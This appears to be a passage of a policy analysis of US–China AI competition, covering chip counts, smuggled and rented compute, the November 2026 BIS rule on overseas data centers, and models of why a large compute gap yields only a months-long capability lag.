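CSIS projected 14.3 million chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China. CSIS notes that this ratio understates the gap in computing power because it counts an H20 the same as a far faster American chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch also estimates that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled.

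The US advantage is much larger in newly made chips than in the chips each country already has, because China bought many chips before the controls became strict, and they still work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the US advantage is 21 to 49 times when counting only chips produced in 2026. The range depends on whether Nvidia's newest chips run on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. If new production stayed this unequal, the total US advantage would rise toward that range as older chips wore out.

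Anthropic's paper attributes the figure of 11 to one to "one study", which it does not name in the text. The figure is for the ratio if Washington tightened its controls, not the present ratio. It is plausible because it lies between Epoch's estimate for all the chips since 2022 and IFP's for new ones. But without the study's assumptions, readers cannot tell how much of the advantage would come from stopping smuggling, rental or legal sales.

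National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American training runs, and that it could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips. This would matter a great deal if Beijing took chips from other companies and gave them to a single lab. But such a cluster would not match the largest American sites today. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. China may have larger clusters of Nvidia chips, but Horinger roughly shows what Huawei's own chips can support.

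### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics have said since 2022 that blocking American chips would push Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that controls may lead China to develop advanced chips faster and build supply chains that later controls can't reach. He thinks this risk matters most if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030, as Anthropic does, might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now.

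China's spending gives the objection some support. Its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Anthropic points out that the fund existed years before the controls, so the controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency. But the increase was larger after 2022 (69%) than before (47%). China's purchases of chipmaking equipment also rose, from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, though some of that was stockpiling and much was for older types of chips. The comparison with the years before 2022 is also imperfect, because the United States had already begun to restrict Huawei in 2019.

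Production data support the objection much less. Huawei's output of Ascend chips has grown quickly since 2024, and the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. But much of this growth depended on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2026, only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are likely to use Chinese HBM.

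More demand can't increase Huawei's output much while the company lacks memory and advanced chipmaking equipment. The ban on chip sales brings Huawei customers, but the controls on equipment and memory keep it from supplying them all. IFP therefore expects American chips to add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese ones. It also expects Beijing to keep demand for domestic chips high through its purchasing rules. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, cited by Anthropic, also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

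The objection is stronger for software. Chinese labs that have to use Ascend chips find faults and help Huawei fix them, and Nvidia built much of its software advantage through this kind of work with demanding customers. If the memory shortage eases around 2030, Huawei could have better software and loyal customers for its larger output. That would be a drawback of the chip ban, but it would come after the period in which Anthropic wants the US to hold its lead.

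### What each side expects from 2027 to 2030

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each with about twice the performance of the previous chip. It plans to release its first AI chip with LogicFolding, a method of stacking processor layers, in 2030. It hopes that by 2031 this method will give its chips as many transistors per square millimeter as a 1.4-nanometer process, without EUV machines. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processor layers in 2028, starting from a process that is already about twice as dense as Huawei's.

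Epoch doubts that Huawei can close the gap by 2030. It breaks the gap into two parts, assuming that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

This gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200 times, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100 times, in 2028. China's memory supply improves greatly, but Nvidia's chips also get much more computing power out of each gigabyte.

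Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Counting HBM from all sources, Huawei now produces just under 4% as much as Nvidia, but that share could fall to about 1% as its stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. Smuggling could soften that fall, but Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

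Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China would still be far behind, but Huawei would be making over ten times as much computing power as in 2026.

Others expect China to solve its memory and manufacturing problems sooner. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that China's HBM is only one generation behind and expects the next generation in 2027, while Epoch estimates that it is two generations behind. CSIS reports that Huawei was aiming for volume production with a Chinese EUV machine by 2027, but Epoch does not expect such machines until after 2030. A working prototype would not settle the disagreement, because a factory also needs the machine to run reliably and produce chips at an acceptable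 yield.

Bernstein Research, cited by Forkast, projects that Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Morgan Stanley expects a share of 86% in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Both market share forecasts could be right even if Epoch is right about the gap, because Huawei can dominate a Chinese market that remains much smaller than the American one. Bernstein's projection that capacity will exceed demand is harder to reconcile with Chinese labs' complaints that they can't get enough computing power.

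If the controls stay in place, American companies should keep a very large advantage in new computing power through 2028, the year by which Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. A change in US policy could reduce that advantage faster than Chinese chip production could. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

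## Smuggled and rented chips, and the rule of November 2026

Export controls widen the gap in computing power only if Chinese companies can't get the same chips another way. Smugglers bring controlled chips into China in breach of US law, and data centers in other countries rent them to Chinese customers. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, mainly targets rentals.

### Smuggled chips

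Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but Epoch AI estimates that they supplied a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. That would be the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s, or roughly three-quarters of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

The known cases are large enough to make that figure believable. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The New York Times found that Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, had shipped more than $5 billion of US technology. Those sums would buy about 190,000 and 125,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for Nvidia's B300.

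These totals don't show how many chips Chinese companies received illegally. An investigation doesn't prove that a company broke the law, and companies can lawfully ship American chips to many countries. Megaspeed once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, so it may have meant to use some of its chips there. Researchers could count such chips as smuggled or as rented, so adding the estimates for smuggled and rented chips may count some of them twice.

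Chinese labs seem to use smuggled or rented chips for their best models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, for six leading models. Those labs can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

### Rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether companies with a Chinese parent still needed a license for advanced chips outside China. BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026, that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

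Unlike smuggling, renting chips was legal before the November rule, even in data centers inside the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Carnegie also found that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

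Companies have built data centers to meet the demand. The Carnegie Endowment reports that large cloud providers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

The center of this business is Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calculated from Epoch's data on individual sites that data centers in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. It believes that their tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Large rentals should be easier to police than smuggling, because officials know where the buildings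 are.

A House of Representatives disclosure on November 19 revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The chips would have added roughly as much computing power as ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies already rent abroad.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the total rented. According to the post, 9 million is an upper bound, and the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate.

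| Route | Source of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | about 670,000 |
| Rented, full range | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Rented in large clusters, November 2026 | ChinaTalk | about 1.2 million |
| H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for | House disclosure | 1.12 million, not approved |

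### What the rule requires

BIS issued the restrictions as an interim final rule, which is binding while the public can still comment on it. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, but it doesn't ban rentals. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the government still wanted to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial use.

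The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips that the covered companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so 95 servers, with 760 chips, are enough to cross it, according to National Law Review. With the faster B300, 223 chips are enough. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a license. Connected data centers that share work count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its chips among them.

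The rule covers companies based in China, Macau and more than 20 other places under US arms embargoes, and any company whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is treated like ByteDance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers from elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Taken literally, the rule could cover a European firm that sells an AI service in China, although BIS may not apply it so widely.

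A chip seller needs a license if it knows how the data center will use the chips, and being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. To show that it didn't know, the seller must get information about the data center's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

If a data center starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company after the chips are sold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that requires its permission. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for American operators of foreign data centers.

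The rule also requires a license for advanced chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be shipped on to prohibited users. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license, but their suppliers must report the shipments monthly.

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and have a foreign manufacturer such as TSMC make it. US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer or packaging company can show otherwise. Another article in National Law Review (2026) explains that the November rule removes two ways of showing this for chips from Chinese designers and designers in many other countries. These designers now generally need prior approval.

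This part of the rule affects more than AI chips. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Holland & Knight warns that even chip designers in Israel, a US partner, face disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

**The exemption for recommender systems.** Chinese companies can still rent large amounts of computing power for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the one that chooses a user's next video. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content don't qualify. The exemption may conflict with the rule's own introduction. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the introduction lets data centers serving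 recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requires a license.

Data centers that already rent out more than the threshold also have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. BIS confirmed in guidance on December 1 that the deadline for some of these operators is February 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case.

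Some operators may already have broken US export rules. BIS now says that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent always covered a data center if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. It encourages companies that broke the ban under this reading to report themselves. The reading could apply to the largest Johor contracts, which both sides may have signed believing that renting was legal.

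The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese lab could in principle replace a cluster in Johor with one in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point, but until it does, the gap could be larger than any loophole in Southeast Asia, because the United States has many more chips.

### How many months the rule buys

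ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, estimates its value in "months of compute delay". Suppose that Chinese companies would have had a certain amount of computing power in March without the rule, but reach it only in June with the rule. The delay is three months. As a formula,

delay(t) = t − (the date on which China would have had the same compute without the rule)

The estimate includes chips in China and chips rented abroad, but only those in clusters of more than 2,000, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster. By this measure, rented chips make up about a third of Chinese computing power, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. When ChinaTalk includes smaller clusters, the rented share falls to about a fifth. In April, it had estimated that share at more than a third.

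If 1.2 million H100-equivalents is a third of the computing power in large clusters, those clusters hold 3.6 million. If rented chips are a fifth of Chinese companies' total computing power, that total is at least 6 million, with 4.8 million of it in China. The figure for China seems high, because Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 plus Huawei's expected output for 2026 comes to less than 3 million, although chips smuggled in 2026 and chips from other Chinese designers would add to it. With only about 3 million in China, the rented share would be closer to 30%. If Chinese companies rented only 670,000 H100-equivalents, rentals would make up about 22% of the computing power in large clusters instead of a third.

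For every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, ChinaTalk estimates a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. A simpler calculation shows where such a number could come from. If a country's computing power doubles every D months and a rule removes a share x of it, then

delay = D × log₂(1 / (1 − x))

Stopping a tenth of the rented computing power, which makes up a third of China's total, removes 3.3% of that total. This delays China by 0.6 months if its computing power doubles every year, and by 1.2 months if it doubles every two years. The second figure is closer to ChinaTalk's. The delay is longer when growth is slow because China needs more time to replace the missing chips, so its limited ability to make chips adds to the effect of the rental rule.

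How much the rule stops depends on what it covers, how many licenses BIS grants and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries. ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to this uncertainty. If the three factors multiply, then

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

The following cases use invented inputs and a delay of 1.1 months for every 10 percentage points stopped:

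| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power covered | 60% | 95% |
| Share of that which BIS licenses | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the rest that leaks | 40% | 15% |
| Rented computing power stopped | 22% | 73% |
| Delay by the end of 2028 | 2.4 months | 8 months |

In the weak case, BIS interprets the recommender exemption broadly. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", probably ByteDance. ByteDance uses recommender systems heavily and also builds generative models. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a rented chip was running a recommender or a generative model. Chris McGuire said a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through."

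Delaying Chinese computing power by a month may add less than a month to the US lead, because Chinese labs also learn from stronger American models. If the lead is now six and a half months, weak enforcement would raise it to only about nine months, even if each month of delay added a full month. Strong enforcement would raise it to 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range, if each month of delay added about 0.7 months. Stopping all rentals would delay Chinese computing power by about 11 months, so the rental rule alone could not produce an 18-month lead.

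ChinaTalk's model also leaves out the limits on Chinese-designed chips, which could lengthen the delay. The US lead might grow by less than one would expect from a national total, because the rule could affect labs very differently. For example, it might badly hurt Moonshot but leave DeepSeek with enough chips. Beijing could also move chips in China from other uses to its strongest labs.

### Early effects

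Companies reacted before the February deadline. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern and before BIS published the rule. Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried in The Business Times). Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

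Reuters also reported on November 26 that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The model has about 3 trillion parameters (weights), four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which came out on November 23. One person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule probably didn't cause the delay up to that point, because it had been in force for only a week and existing rental services had until February to get licenses. The same person attributed the delay partly to better defenses against distillation. The rule may delay GLM-5.5 further, but the model's delay is not yet good evidence that the rule works.

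The forecast for Moonshot is more clearly linked to rented chips. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. It usually releases a major model every six months, so Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that K4 could slip to about mid-2027, and that the interval between major releases could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. The person thought capacity in China could not make up the loss.

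That forecast comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete cutoff. Moonshot is already trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The rule applies in Europe too, but smaller clusters remain available, and BIS could license larger ones.

Kyle Chan expects restrictions on rentals to mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. Measures against distillation act sooner because they affect the later training that refines a model between major releases. If he is right, the full effect of the rule will appear only when Chinese labs try to train their next large models in 2027.

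The effect will also differ among companies. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems with its Ascend chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. VOA also reports that Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

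### Doubts about enforcement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department has to enforce the rule, faces accusations of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion, according to ChinaTalk. It also reports that a week after BIS released the rule, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had briefly resigned during a scandal that raised concerns about Chinese access to restricted chips. ChinaTalk sees his return as a reason to doubt that the government will confront Nvidia, which would lose sales if BIS applied the rule strictly.

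BIS has wide discretion because it hasn't said what will count for or against an application. It expects about 100 more applications a year. A few approvals could matter a lot because so much of the known capacity is in three Johor sites. BIS has become much slower at processing licenses in recent years. Slow decisions would tighten the rule for operators that obey it, because they can't continue large rentals after the deadline without a license.

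A court could narrow the rule. WilmerHale questions whether current law gives BIS the authority to regulate computing as a service, particularly when a foreign company provides it. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the agency's powers to cloud computing, but the bill has not become law. An operator with a seven-year contract at stake would have a strong reason to sue, though doing so could put its future supply of chips at risk.

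The supply of future chips is the main source of American leverage. BIS can't switch off chips already running in Malaysia, but it can restrict later shipments to an operator that ignores the deadline. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also says it may put companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List and consider import restrictions or new license requirements for countries that tolerate it. Operators that want to expand need new American chips, so they have good reason to comply. The threat is weaker for an operator whose data center is already full and who can expect years of rent from Chinese customers.

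## Why a large compute gap yields a small capability gap

American AI companies have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, and more compute generally makes better models. One would therefore expect Chinese models to be further behind than they are. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the training runs of both grow g-fold each year. The follower can then train today what the leader could train some time ago:

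lag in years = ln R / ln g

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, if the US has 11 times as much compute as China, the ratio Anthropic expects if Washington tightens its controls, China's lag is about 18 months. A ratio of 7, Epoch's estimate for all chips since 2022, gives a lag of over 14 months, and ChinaTalk's ratio of 16 for AI labs gives almost 21. Yet Chinese models are only four to nine months behind on most tests.

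The formula rests on two false assumptions: that both sides put the same share of their compute into their largest training run, and that a given amount of compute always produces an equally good model.

### Total compute and the largest training run

A model's quality depends on the compute its developer used to build it, which is a small part of the country's total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of models it released (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the top labs.

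American compute is also divided among rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15%, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%.

The group expected China to gather two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which would have 10% of the world's compute. It expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. Under the formula, that ratio implies a lag of three to five months, close to the three to six months it forecast through 2028. But China had not created such a project by late 2026, when Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and others were still training their own flagship models. Concentration therefore explains little of the present gap, though it could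 keep the gap small in future.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) argues that even without a national project, a country short of compute can still make one excellent model, but not many. On this view, controls limit how many frontier labs China can support, and how many customers they can serve, more than they limit the quality of its best model. RAND also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they did not on Epoch's index.

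Serving customers uses much of the extra compute that American labs have, but Chinese labs have customers to serve too. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already used the vast majority of his team's compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If Chinese labs spend a larger share of their compute on customers than American labs do, the gap in research compute is even wider than the gap in total compute, which makes the small capability gap harder to explain.

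### How better training methods shorten the lag

Developers learn every year to get the same results with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Estimates of the yearly improvement for language models in general vary widely. One estimate for pretraining is three times, and two that cover the whole training process are 3.5 and 10 times. Another estimate for pretraining is 2.5 times at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale, which would mean companies with less compute gain less from new methods. Much of the uncertainty arises because outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used since 2024.

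If both sides use the same methods, and these improve a-fold each year, the formula becomes

lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

With training compute still growing fivefold a year, the lags in months are:

| Compute gap | Methods don't improve | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 14.5 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 11 times | 17.9 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| 16 times | 20.7 | 12.3 | 8.5 |

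The same compute gap amounts to a shorter lag when the frontier advances faster. The lag shrinks less if new methods reach the follower late. With an 11-fold compute gap and methods that improve threefold each year, a six-month delay in getting those methods raises the lag from 10.6 months to 13.

The improvement rate in the last column is probably too high, though it would almost solve the puzzle. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains 6.5 points on Epoch's index (ECI) each time its training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If compute grew fivefold and methods improved tenfold each year, the frontier would rise by 25 points a year. If methods improved threefold, it would rise by 18. The measured pace is 14 points a year, so the lower estimates of how fast methods improve fit better.

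On the index, an 11-fold compute gap corresponds to 6.5 × ln 11, or 15.6 points, which is about 13 months of progress at the frontier. Epoch measured a gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, which corresponds to only a 3.4-fold compute gap. Chinese labs must therefore be making up a factor of about three in some other way. The factor is two if the true compute gap is 7-fold, and almost five if it is 16-fold.

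### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leader has to use most of its compute to find out which ideas work. A follower that could skip all this exploration would need only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute to make the same models, which would cancel a tenfold compute disadvantage.

Followers do skip some of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Simply knowing that something is possible lets a lab concentrate on it.

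Spending records give only weak evidence of how large the saving is, because they cover just three companies and have wide error margins. If followers needed fewer experiments, final training runs would make up a larger share of their research and development compute than at OpenAI. Denain and Wu found that the share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax but 12.3% at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share would also fall to about 12% without its video models.

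Copying also works in both directions. Chinese labs have developed many ways to save compute, partly because they have so little. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) lists models that use only part of their weights for each word, ways of handling long texts with less compute, and less precise number formats. Chinese labs publish much of this work, so American labs can use it too. If a method makes both sides twice as efficient, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same.

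Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving its models. Epoch thinks distillation helps followers more, and guesses that it narrows the compute gap "several times" over. That agrees with the factor of two to five above, but both figures are rough.

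### What DeepSeek's costs included

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from its V3 model. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Judged by compute alone, that gap would mean a lag of 17 months. But R1 came out four months after o1's first preview and matched o1 on some benchmarks.

Many news reports said that DeepSeek had done this for about $6 million. The figure comes from the technical report on V3, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

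At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project says the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. That matches an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of the cost of all DeepSeek's servers, which could be used for many models. A figure between the two is more sensible for the compute used to develop V3. If the final training run made up the same share of research and development compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would be $25 million to $45 million.

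Comparisons with American models should also account for release dates. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released seven months before R1, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's final run was therefore perhaps several times cheaper, and ordinary progress in methods over those months explains part of the difference. The AI Futures Project adds that American models released around the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price.

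DeepSeek also depended on American hardware. It trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 export limits and that BIS restricted a year later. RAND blames errors in the 2022 specifications for letting such chips through. R1 therefore shows how much a skilled lab could do with good American chips, but it is little evidence of what the same lab could have done if the 2022 rule had worked as intended.

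### What could widen the gap

The compute gap itself may grow. If Chinese labs keep making up the same share of it by other means, each doubling adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points, which is about four months at the present pace. Starting from a lag of six and a half months, the compute gap would have to grow as follows:

| Lag in months | Growth needed in the compute gap |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 times |
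| 18 | 8 times |
| 24 | 23 times |

The low end of Anthropic's range looks achievable by this measure. IFP's ratio for chips made in 2026 is three to seven times Epoch's ratio for all chips made since 2022. If the ratio for all chips rose by that much, the lag would grow to between 13 and 17 months. Such an increase would take several years of strict enforcement, and a 24-month lag would require a far larger one.

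A slowdown in scaling would also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI notes that top labs have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a growing share of it, which can't continue forever. If training compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, the same compute gap would take more months to cover, but each month would bring a smaller gain in capability.

**Automated research.** Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research. It argues that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead, a conclusion that suits its commercial interests.

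The AI Futures Project also thinks compute matters more than people. It modeled a lab whose research staff grew a thousandfold through AI, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, and found that progress would be only 25 times as fast because the lab would lack compute to test its ideas. The group concludes that having two to four times as much talent would hardly help China. That may go too far, because if research speed followed a simple power law, those figures would imply that four times the talent made research up to 1.9 times as fast.

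Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already be speeding itself up without any growth in chips or staff. The strength of the feedback is

feedback = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of methods and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, assuming that better methods raise capability as much as extra compute does. Progress would sustain its own acceleration only if the feedback were above 1, which would require each extra ECI point to make research about 15% more productive.

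The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per ECI point. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. By 2026, after a rise of 16 ECI points, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but they stress that the effect is probably increasing, so the feedback could soon cross the threshold.

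Feedback below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9% a point, its strength is about 0.56, so an improvement in methods would eventually lead to a second one 56% as large, then a third 31% as large, and so on. The whole series would add up to 2.3 times the original improvement. Anthropic's claim could therefore hold without runaway progress, but only if the extra improvements stay inside the lab that made them. Anthropic itself says Chinese labs use American models to speed up their own research, so the leader would gain most if it kept its best research models private.

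Use of AI in research is growing fast. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Both figures measure how much researchers use AI, and use may grow much faster than discoveries. ChinAI cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

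### What the controls have caused

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to American chips. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated one part of the sanctions' effect, which was to make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Without that increase, the same spending would have bought 1.6 times as much compute, which is worth about three ECI points, or two and a half months of lag.

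The true effect could be larger, because companies might have spent more if they could buy the best chips freely, or smaller, because Chinese labs have less money and would still have less if the controls were lifted. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025.

**What Chinese executives say.** Lin said American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute and can put huge amounts of it into next-generation research. Speakers at the same Beijing conference saw a less than 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These people know their own labs well, and Beijing's official line gives them little reason to exaggerate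 the effect of US controls. But a compute shortage also gives them a convenient excuse for trailing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic about China's chances and said Chinese labs also lacked willingness to take risks.

**Service limits.** DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from software developers for part of February 2025, citing a shortage of server capacity. This fits the view that a lack of chips hurts Chinese labs most when they serve customers. Jordan Schneider argues in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that a lab can follow closely behind the frontier and still lack the compute to sell its models widely, which leaves it less revenue to invest in the next model. But a shortage alone doesn't prove that export controls are responsible, because demand for a popular model can exceed supply anywhere. Anthropic, for example, has also had to look for more compute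 to meet demand.

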